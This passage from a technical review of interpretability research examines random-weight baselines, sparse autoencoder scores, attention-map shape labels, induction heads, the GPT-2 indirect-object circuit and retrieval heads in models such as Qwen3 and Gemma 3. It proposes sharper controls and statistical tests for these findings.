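The activity result might even reverse. If the random weights are small, attention is nearly even, so all four heads in a group average the same values in nearly the same proportions, and their activity would correlate almost perfectly. Heads in different groups might correlate nearly as well, because every head averages over more tokens as the prompt goes on, which tends to shrink the average. GPT-2's random copy is consistent with this. Its modularity, which measures how far the correlations concentrate within communities, was 0.008, against 0.176 for the trained model. If Llama behaves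 the same way, then training made heads in the same group less alike than they started, and a correlation of 0.360 is not evidence that they learned to work together.

A partly random model would be a better control than a fully random one. *The Dead Salmons* lists re-initialising a single block as one alternative. In Llama, the analyst could keep the trained key and value weights and randomise only the query and output weights. Any resemblance left between heads in the same group would then come from the weights they share.

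### Two baselines for a known circuit

The GPT-2 experiment tests whether the communities match a published circuit for indirect object identification, in which 26 heads fill seven roles. Li and colleagues measure agreement by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role and 1 if each determines the other. They also report purity, the share of heads that are in the main community for their role. The ranges cover two versions of the activity measure.

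| Communities and labels | Agreement | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, true labels | 0.37–0.41 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Random weights, true labels | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, shuffled labels | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

Shuffled labels give higher agreement than random weights do. When there are fewer than four heads per role, chance alone puts agreement above zero. If every head had its own community, agreement would be about 0.7 for any labels. Shuffling the labels keeps the trained model's communities, so it measures the agreement those communities produce by chance.

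The random copy has different communities, and its near-zero modularity means there was little structure to divide. If almost all of the 26 heads fall in one community, agreement drops towards 0 while purity rises towards 100%. The random copy has lower agreement and higher purity than the shuffled labels, so its heads are probably concentrated in one community. Its agreement of 0.05 is therefore not the chance level for the trained model. It is better to compare the trained model's 0.37–0.41 with the shuffled labels' 0.17, which is still a clear difference.

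However, neither baseline accounts for depth. The seven roles sit at different depths, and shuffling labels among all 26 heads destroys that arrangement. Suppose we ignore activity and put the heads of the first six layers in one community and those of the last six in another. Using the circuit's published head positions, agreement is 0.43 and purity is 0.96. With three communities of four layers each, agreement is 0.57 and purity is 0.88. Both crude partitions score higher than the trained model's communities on both measures.

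Li and colleagues report strong correlations within layers, so their communities may largely follow depth. Shuffling labels only among heads in the same or neighbouring layers would test whether the communities contain information about roles beyond what depth explains. Without that test, the result shows that training produced communities related to the circuit, but not that these communities reflect what the circuit's heads do.

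Random weights should also match the trained ones in scale. Li and colleagues found that the largest connection strength differed by a factor of about 100,000 between the trained and random copies. Each strength is the size of a product of four matrices, so making the weights in each matrix 18 times larger would be enough to produce that difference.

### Interpretability scores on random transformers

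Work on sparse autoencoders has also used random-weight controls, with more care about scale. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature. Since there are too many features to inspect by hand, a language model writes a description of each one from examples. The feature's interpretability score measures how well the model can then use that description to tell real activations from false ones.

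Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the weights from before training, new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and new random weights of the same kind but with the trained token embeddings kept. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, with new noise each time a token occurred. They trained a separate autoencoder on 100 million tokens for each layer they examined and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

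In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so the remaining difference is hard to quantify.

A random transformer still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. The untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had features for "trainers" and "papers", for example, which are easy to describe. The noise control has no such features because its words have no consistent vectors. A high score may therefore mean only that a feature responds to particular words.

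Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature does separate trained models from random ones. This entropy is low if the feature responds to one word and high if it responds to many. It rose with depth in trained models and mostly stayed lower in random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

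The study covers only one model family, one training corpus for the autoencoders and one explainer model. A dictionary for the largest model has about 262,000 features, and if 1% of them were abstract, a sample of 100 would contain none about 37% of the time. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanations, and found that such choices dominate the variation in scores. A comparison of trained and random models therefore has to use the same settings for both, as Heap and colleagues did.

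These experiments examined the residual stream, not attention heads, but the problem probably applies to heads too. In the first layer of a random transformer, a head's attention score for a pair of tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions. The head therefore consistently attends more to some words than to others, and an automated description of those words could score well.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a close match, and 52% of features were stable. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, although the interpretability scores could still be high.

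Stability across seeds is a useful addition, but it doesn't measure learning directly, because a pattern that the architecture imposes could also reappear with every seed. An unstable feature isn't necessarily meaningless either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together occupy a region of activation space that does reappear.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept some of the autoencoder's parts at or close to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The comparison tests whether the autoencoder has learned anything, not whether the language model has.

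A baseline called "random" can still allow a lot of learning. One that matched the full autoencoder's interpretability let each direction move as long as its cosine with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Under that limit, a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

### Labelling attention maps by shape

Shape labels raise the same problem for attention maps. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, reorders the tokens of an attention map to fit one of nine shapes, such as a band along the diagonal or a set of square blocks. The map is labeled with the shape that leaves the smallest sum of squared attention weights outside it, with a penalty for shapes that cover more of the map. The "arrowhead" shape, which is the diagonal plus one full row and one full column, fits an attention sink because every token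 puts weight in the sink's column.

On 20 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens, the arrowhead accounted for 69% of labels in GPT-2, 67% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the other labels were block shapes, mainly in the first three or four layers. Arrowhead labels were consistent from passage to passage. In five of the passages, the sink in Qwen2.5-7B wasn't the first token, and the arrowhead almost disappeared unless the method could reorder the tokens. Reordering gives the method an advantage over measures that use only the first token.

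Ermakov's baseline puts the tokens in random order, and the chosen shape typically fits the original order 8 to 14 times better. But random reordering also destroys the triangular form that the causal mask imposes. If a head has learned nothing and attends evenly to all visible tokens, the rows for early tokens hold most of the squared weight, because those tokens have few others to attend to. By Ermakov's formula, two blocks in the original order score 0.21 (lower is better) and the arrowhead scores 0.67, so this head would get a block label. The blocks would also fit about five times better than in random order.

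Some of the block labels in early layers could therefore come from the architecture rather than training. Ermakov describes most block-labelled heads as attending to a wide local window, which would be more than evenly spread attention, but labelling the heads of a random-weight model would show how many block labels appear without training. The same calculation suggests that such a model would have few arrowheads, which fits the other evidence that strong sinks require training.

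The arrowhead label doesn't require a strong sink, though. If a head gives the first token 10% of its weight and spreads the other 90% evenly over all visible tokens, the arrowhead scores 0.31, higher than any other shape, because squaring the weights makes the contribution of that 90% tiny. The 67–80% therefore can't be compared with the earlier counts of sink heads, which included only heads above a minimum average weight.

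A shape label describes where most of the squared weight goes, but a head's function may depend on the rest. In a 512-token passage with 12 apostrophes, for example, about 98% of the squared weight of Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would fit the arrowhead, and the label would not reflect the 12 rows that distinguish this head from any other sink. The label also doesn't involve the values, so it can't show what a head writes. Ermakov correctly predicted the label for 81–89% of maps from four simple statistics, including the entropy of the weights and the average distance from the diagonal. Shape labels are convenient for sorting heads before an experiment, but finding out what an arrowhead head does still requires ablating it on text where it attends to something else.

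## Induction, indirect-object and retrieval heads under these checks

Induction heads, the indirect-object circuit and retrieval heads are probably the three best-known findings about attention heads. Researchers found them in different kinds of model, so the possible architectural explanations differ for each.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Tanaka" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head helps the model predict "Tanaka", using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's residual stream, so the residual stream at "Tanaka" records that it follows "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the key containing this record. The head then attends to "Tanaka", and its output raises that token's score as the next token.

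Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in small attention-only models in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues reported it in larger models a year later. The usual test feeds the model random tokens and then repeats them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses $N=1{,}000$ tokens repeated once, and gives each head the score

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\alpha_{N+t,\;t+1}$$

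where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Token $N+t$ repeats token $t$, so token $t+1$ is the one that followed the earlier copy. Attention spread evenly over all visible tokens would score about 0.0007.

The target is always 999 tokens back, so a head that attended at that fixed distance would get a perfect score without matching anything. Real heads with stripes that far back put very little weight on them, but varying $N$ easily rules this out. The choice of $N$ also matters in models with sliding windows. In Gemma 3's local layers, the window is 1,024 tokens, including the current one, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A local head can therefore reach 999 tokens back, but with $N=1{,}100$ it would score zero whatever it had learned.

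A head can score below 1 without failing often. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) constructs a two-layer circuit that compares the last $k$ tokens with every earlier stretch of $k$ tokens. In the simplest case, it weights each stretch by $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of matching tokens and $\beta$ is learned. With $k=2$ and $\beta=3$, if one earlier stretch matches fully, four match in one place and 95 don't match, the full match gets 70% of the attention and the partial matches share 14%. Partial matches are useful when exact ones are rare, and small transformers trained on synthetic sequences learned the predicted attention patterns.

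The same construction can give a start token a fixed weight, which pulls the prediction towards uniform when there is little evidence. A weight of $e^5$ gives the start token 20% of the attention in the example above, or 46% if another non-match replaces the full match. On text without repeats, an induction head could easily be mistaken for an attention sink.

### Induction heads across architectures

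*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) offers some of the best recent evidence on GPT-2 Small, which has learned position vectors and multi-head attention. Wang measured from the weights alone how well each head's output lines up with what every later head reads, then used an algorithm to divide the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave like induction heads on repeated text. Head 11 of layer 4, a previous-token head, had the strongest connection to the keys of all five.

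Wang then fixed each head's weighted average of values at its mean over ordinary text and measured how much the model still gained from seeing 128 random tokens a second time. Freezing the community removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing each of five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, so the heads' depth can't explain the result. Freezing only the five named heads removed 60.8%. The named heads therefore matter, but calling them the model's induction mechanism leaves out more than a third of the effect.

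The community result held in six models, including Pythia models, which use rotary encoding. In the larger models, a community can take up more than half of a layer's heads. This leaves too few other heads for a separate control set with the same number of heads in each layer, so the comparison is less clean in those cases.

A second experiment by Wang is weaker evidence for the rotary models. Deleting two chosen directions from the residual stream removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models. But in Pythia-2.8B it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats, leaving the model too damaged to copy anything. For comparison, guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. In GPT-2 Small, the same kind of deletion removed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss by 1.6 nats, still a fivefold rise in perplexity.

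The evidence for GQA is thinner. Some query heads in Qwen2.5 attend strongly to the token they should copy. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, six removals did 80% of the possible damage to induction, but each may have taken out a whole KV group. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one shared vector. Five of its 192 heads scored as induction heads, all in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector forces them into one layer, which is possible. However, three of the four induction heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit are also in one layer, and that model's heads don't share keys or values. Training the same latent-attention model with ordinary attention instead would test the idea.

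Recurrence across these designs counts against an artifact because the possible artifacts differ from model to model. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 store their query, key and value weights in different layouts, so one slicing mistake is unlikely to produce the same false result in all three. GPT-2 has no rotary pairs, and neither GPT-2 nor Pythia has KV groups, so neither feature can be the common cause. All the models have a causal mask and softmax, but these don't depend on which tokens are repeated, so they can't direct attention to the token after an earlier copy. Wang found that connections between heads are at chance level in untrained models and that strong ones appear within the first thousand training steps.

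Induction is therefore a learned function that these architectural features don't explain, though they do affect how models carry it out. In GPT-2 Small, the heads in layers 1 and 2 read the learned position vectors, while a rotary model can find the previous token with its fast pairs. Under GQA, every query head in a group can use the keys that record the previous token. This could make it easier for several induction heads to form in one group, but nobody seems to have tested it.

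### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The correct continuation of "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" is "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Tan and colleagues call the result the standard worked example of finding a circuit head by head.

Three of the classes detect that "John" has occurred before: duplicate-token heads, previous-token heads and induction heads. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the last token, where they change the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Negative name movers lower it, and backup name movers take over if researchers disable the main ones.

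The original evidence came from patching one path at a time, such as the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries. The researchers also replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, and the remaining 26 heads reproduced about 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names.

GPT-2 Small has neither KV groups nor rotary encoding, so neither can explain its indirect-object circuit. In a recent test, the roles of the circuit's heads matched communities of correlated heads better in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, but depth alone could account for that match. The original patching evidence for the circuit doesn't depend on this test. The remaining objections concern the method.

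One choice that affects the result is what replaces a head's output. The original study used averages over prompts built from the same sentence templates but with three unrelated names. These averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model chooses between Mary and John when the rest of the network supplies everything else. If the outputs were replaced with zeros instead, the circuit would probably need more heads.

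Later studies use "mean ablation" for different edits, which makes their results hard to compare. *The Communication Map* freezes a head's weighted average of values. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* sets a head's attention scores to their mean, so the head attends evenly to everything and still writes an average of the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also tries replacing a head's output with that of another randomly chosen head, which may be a vector that later layers never normally receive from the replaced head.

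The logit difference can stay the same even when the model's prediction changes. Suppose the model scores "Mary" at 15 and "John" at 12, and an ablation lowers them to 7 and 4 while "the" stays at 9. The difference is still 3, but the model now predicts "the". An overall score of 87% could also be the average of 60% on half of the prompts and 114% on the rest. Reporting how often the circuit alone ranks the right name first, along with the spread across prompts, would address both problems.

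The count also depends on whether researchers count the heads that are enough for a behaviour or the removals that break it. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, two removals were enough to do 80% damage on this task in Pythia-1.4B. This is consistent with a circuit of 26 heads, because losing a few necessary heads can break a circuit that needs many. Backup heads complicate the count further.

The indirect-object circuit has been partly recovered in rotary models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked the indirect-object task, among others, in Pythia, and Xu's procedure found heads that matter for it in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, though the circuits differed. *Architecture, Not Scale* seems to be the only attempt to recover the circuit in GQA models. It ranks heads by how much disrupting them hurts performance but doesn't check for the circuit's seven roles, and its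 top result in Qwen2.5-1.5B may be a layer-0 component that everything the model does depends on.

A proper attempt could start by finding the name movers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, that is, the query heads that attend from the last token to the recipient's name and whose output raises that name's score, whichever name it is. An analyst would then patch only those heads' queries, using a prompt in which a different name is repeated, and see whether their attention moves. GQA doesn't make this harder, because each query head has its own queries. Patching an induction head's keys would be less selective, because the three other heads in its group share those keys and their attention would change too.

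### Scoring a retrieval head by what it writes

Retrieval heads fetch information from far back in a long prompt. Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified them with "needle" tests, which hide a short fact in a long, unrelated text. Their method credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model generates next. This works for literal copying but fails when the head attends to one token and outputs another. For example, if the needle says that Yuki lives next to a museum in Helsinki and the question asks who has been to Finland, a head may attend to the museum's name and output "Yuki". On questions of this kind, the best head's score under Wu's method drops from 0.97 to 0.03.

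Gema and colleagues score what the head writes instead. For a head reading source token $j$ as the model generates answer token $y$, the contribution is

$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\,u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to $j$, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of $y$. The head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the average amount from an equally long stretch of other text. In the study's illustrative example, the 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve average tokens from the rest of the text would contribute 0.23, so the score is about 4.5.

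The study tests the heads it finds by replacing their queries with a fixed average query before rotation. This is a good choice for GQA models because it leaves the shared keys and values intact. The other heads in the same group therefore work as before in that layer, and "50 heads" means 50 query heads.

However, the paper describes the edit inconsistently. One appendix says the code substitutes the average query, while another says it sets the queries to zero. These edits could have very different effects. If the average query gives the start token a scaled score of 8 and 3,000 other tokens a score of 0, the start token keeps about half of the attention. With a zero query, it gets 0.03%, and the head writes an average of the whole text into the residual stream. The descriptions also differ on whether the edit applies to every token or only while the model is answering.

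### Fifty heads in Qwen3-8B

Gema and colleagues measure answers by ROUGE-L, which is higher when more of the correct answer appears, in order, in the output. They tested 800 questions that they hadn't used to select the heads. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any edit:

| Heads edited | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Top 5 by the new score | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by the new score | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle only | 0.148 |
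| Top 50 by Wu's method, literal needles | 0.292 |
| Random heads, all set sizes up to 50 | 0.358–0.402 |

The 50 heads are about 4% of the model's 1,152 query heads. Recall of stored facts and simple arithmetic stayed near their original levels, so the edit didn't break the model altogether. But those tests use short prompts, so a score of exactly zero might still mean the model had stopped giving sensible answers to long ones. Asking "What is 47 + 23?" after 3,000 tokens of unrelated text would test this.

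The random heads weren't matched by layer; the paper says only that they were sampled uniformly. Qwen3-8B's top ten heads all lie in layers 29 to 34, which make up a sixth of the model. Only about eight of 50 random heads would fall there. If the top 50 are concentrated in the same way, disabling them removes about a quarter of the heads in those layers, while the random control removes far fewer. The study also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which did little harm. Late heads tend to have larger scores of either sign, so many of these 50 may also come from late layers, which would make them a partial substitute for a layer-matched control. Publishing their layer numbers would show how close a substitute they are.

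Layer-matched controls are fairly easy to arrange. *The Communication Map* uses them, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* draws random heads from chosen layers. For Qwen3-8B, the best control would be 50 random heads, with the same number in each layer as the top 50.

The result is better evidence about the 50 heads as a group than about any single head. When the researchers instead patched heads one at a time, only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B were the same. The new method also doesn't always outperform scoring by attention alone. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads by attention left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by the new method.

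### Do retrieval heads cluster in KV groups?

Query heads in a KV group read the same keys and values, so retrieval heads might cluster in a few groups. Gema and colleagues averaged the scores within each KV group, took the ten highest-scoring groups in each model, and counted the distinct group numbers among them.

| Model | Layers × KV groups per layer | Layers of the top ten | Different group numbers | Expected by chance |
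|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 × 8 | 29–34 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 × 8 | 30–38 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 × 8 | 54–62 | 6 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 × 8 | 27–57 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 × 8 | 0–47 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 × 16 | 41–53 | 8 | 7.6 |

The expected figure is easy to derive. With $G$ groups per layer, a randomly chosen group has a given number with probability $1/G$, so all ten miss that number with probability $(1-1/G)^{10}$. The expected count of different numbers is therefore

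$$G\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)^{10}\right]$$

which is 5.9 for $G=8$ and 7.6 for $G=16$. Chance alone makes the count vary by about one either way, so all six results are unremarkable.

But this count can't detect clustering, because group numbers are arbitrary in each layer. If each of ten layers had all its retrieval heads in a single KV group, the strongest clustering possible, the ten groups would still have random numbers and the expected count would be 5.9. Averaging the scores within groups also hides whether one head or all four produced a high average.

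A better test would stay within layers and use individual query heads. Take the top 50 heads, and let $n_\ell$ be the number in layer $\ell$ and $n_{\ell g}$ the number in group $g$ of that layer. Then count the pairs that share a group, and compare the total with its expected value when the labels are shuffled among the heads in each layer:

$$T=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{g}\binom{n_{\ell g}}{2},\qquad E[T]=\frac{r-1}{H-1}\sum_{\ell}\binom{n_\ell}{2}$$

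Here $H$ is the number of query heads per layer and $r$ the number per group. In Qwen3-8B, $H=32$ and $r=4$, so two heads in the same layer share a group with probability 3/31. If the top 50 heads were spread evenly over five layers, about 22 of their 225 same-layer pairs would share a group by chance. Finding 50 such pairs would be clear evidence of clustering.

Gema and colleagues report a result that hints at what such a test might find. When they added a learned correction for the effect of later layers to the score, it picked out two extra heads in Gemma-3-27B, numbers 26 and 27 of layer 11. That model has 32 query heads and 16 KV heads per layer, so if the heads are numbered from zero, as the study's layers are, both use KV head 13. Two heads chosen at random from a layer would share a KV head one time in 31, but a single pair is weak evidence.

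Clustering alone wouldn't show that training gathered retrieval heads together. The score multiplies each head's attention by shared values, so a value vector that carries the answer can raise the score of every head that reads it. The analyst could recompute the scores with each head attending evenly to all tokens. If the clustering remained, the shared values and the output weights would be enough to produce it. If the clustering disappeared, that would mean it depends on where the heads attend, which could still be due to shared keys. Disabling each head's queries separately would then show how many heads in a group the model relies on.

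### Gemma 3 and its full-attention layers

The layer pattern described earlier for Gemma-3-27B, with full attention in layers 5, 11, 17 and so on, applies to every model size in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In Gemma-3-12B, the top ten heads by the new score lie in layers 0, 35, 41 and 47. The last three are among the eight layers, out of 48, that have full attention. Four layers chosen at random would include at least three of those eight about 1% of the time. Patching single heads gives a similar result, with the top heads in layers 35 to 45 and most of them near 41.

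For Gemma-3-27B, the top ten KV groups span layers 41 to 53. Both end layers have full attention, and so does layer 11, where the two extra heads appeared. This suggests that the top groups may all be in the full-attention layers of that range, which are 41, 47 and 53. Qwen3 has full attention in every layer and its top heads are still late, so Gemma's placement of full attention doesn't explain the preference for late layers in general.

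The mask explains only part of the pattern in Gemma. The prompts have 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the lengths and needle positions are evenly spaced, the needle falls within a local head's reach in roughly two-fifths of the trials, so local heads are at a disadvantage but not excluded. Recomputing the scores from only those trials would show whether the full-attention heads still score higher when both kinds can attend to the needle.

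Layer 0 is the exception, a local layer that single-head patching doesn't pick out. Its heads read token embeddings that no earlier layer has combined, so they can't infer that a museum is in Finland. At most they can favour names. Gema and colleagues consider two explanations. The score may not account for what later layers do to these heads' output, or other heads may compensate when one is patched. The first seems more likely here, because the layer has no access to the needle's meaning.

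Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small models that alternate full-attention layers with more efficient ones, either sliding-window or recurrent. At test time, they limited one kind of layer at a time to about the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting full attention sharply worsened predictions that depend on distant text, while limiting the efficient layers barely affected them. Sliding windows of 2,048 tokens or fewer were already within the limit, so it could not have affected them. The result for recurrent layers is more informative, because they could have carried distant information and mostly didn't. Retrieval heads also formed later in training in models with larger windows, perhaps because those models could predict more of the text without them.

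Retrieval in these mixed models is therefore a function that the heads learn and the models use, but the layer design largely determines where it can develop.

Position encoding also seems to affect how models retrieve. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) patched the residual stream in 22 models to see whether they looked up an item by its place in a list or by its content. The ratio of answers that followed place to answers that followed content was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform rotary encoding and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary it between layers, including Gemma 3. The 22 models come from only eight families, four of each type, so the probability of a split this clean arising by chance is about 1 in 70, rather than the 1 in half a million it would be if the models were independent.

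Three matched models from Qiao and colleagues' study provide a better test. Each has 665 million parameters:

| Design | Ratio after 16K-token training | Ratio after 32K-token extension |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary throughout | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Half sliding-window layers, rotary throughout | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Half sliding-window layers, no rotary encoding in full-attention layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

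Removing rotary encoding from the full-attention layers roughly halved the ratio, while sliding windows alone didn't lower it. This is good evidence that position encoding changes the method of retrieval, though each design was trained only once. This effect doesn't explain Gemma 3, which keeps rotary encoding in every layer and still falls on the content side. The cause could be its different rotary bases, its higher share of local layers or its training data. Separating these would take matched models that differ in only one of them at a time.
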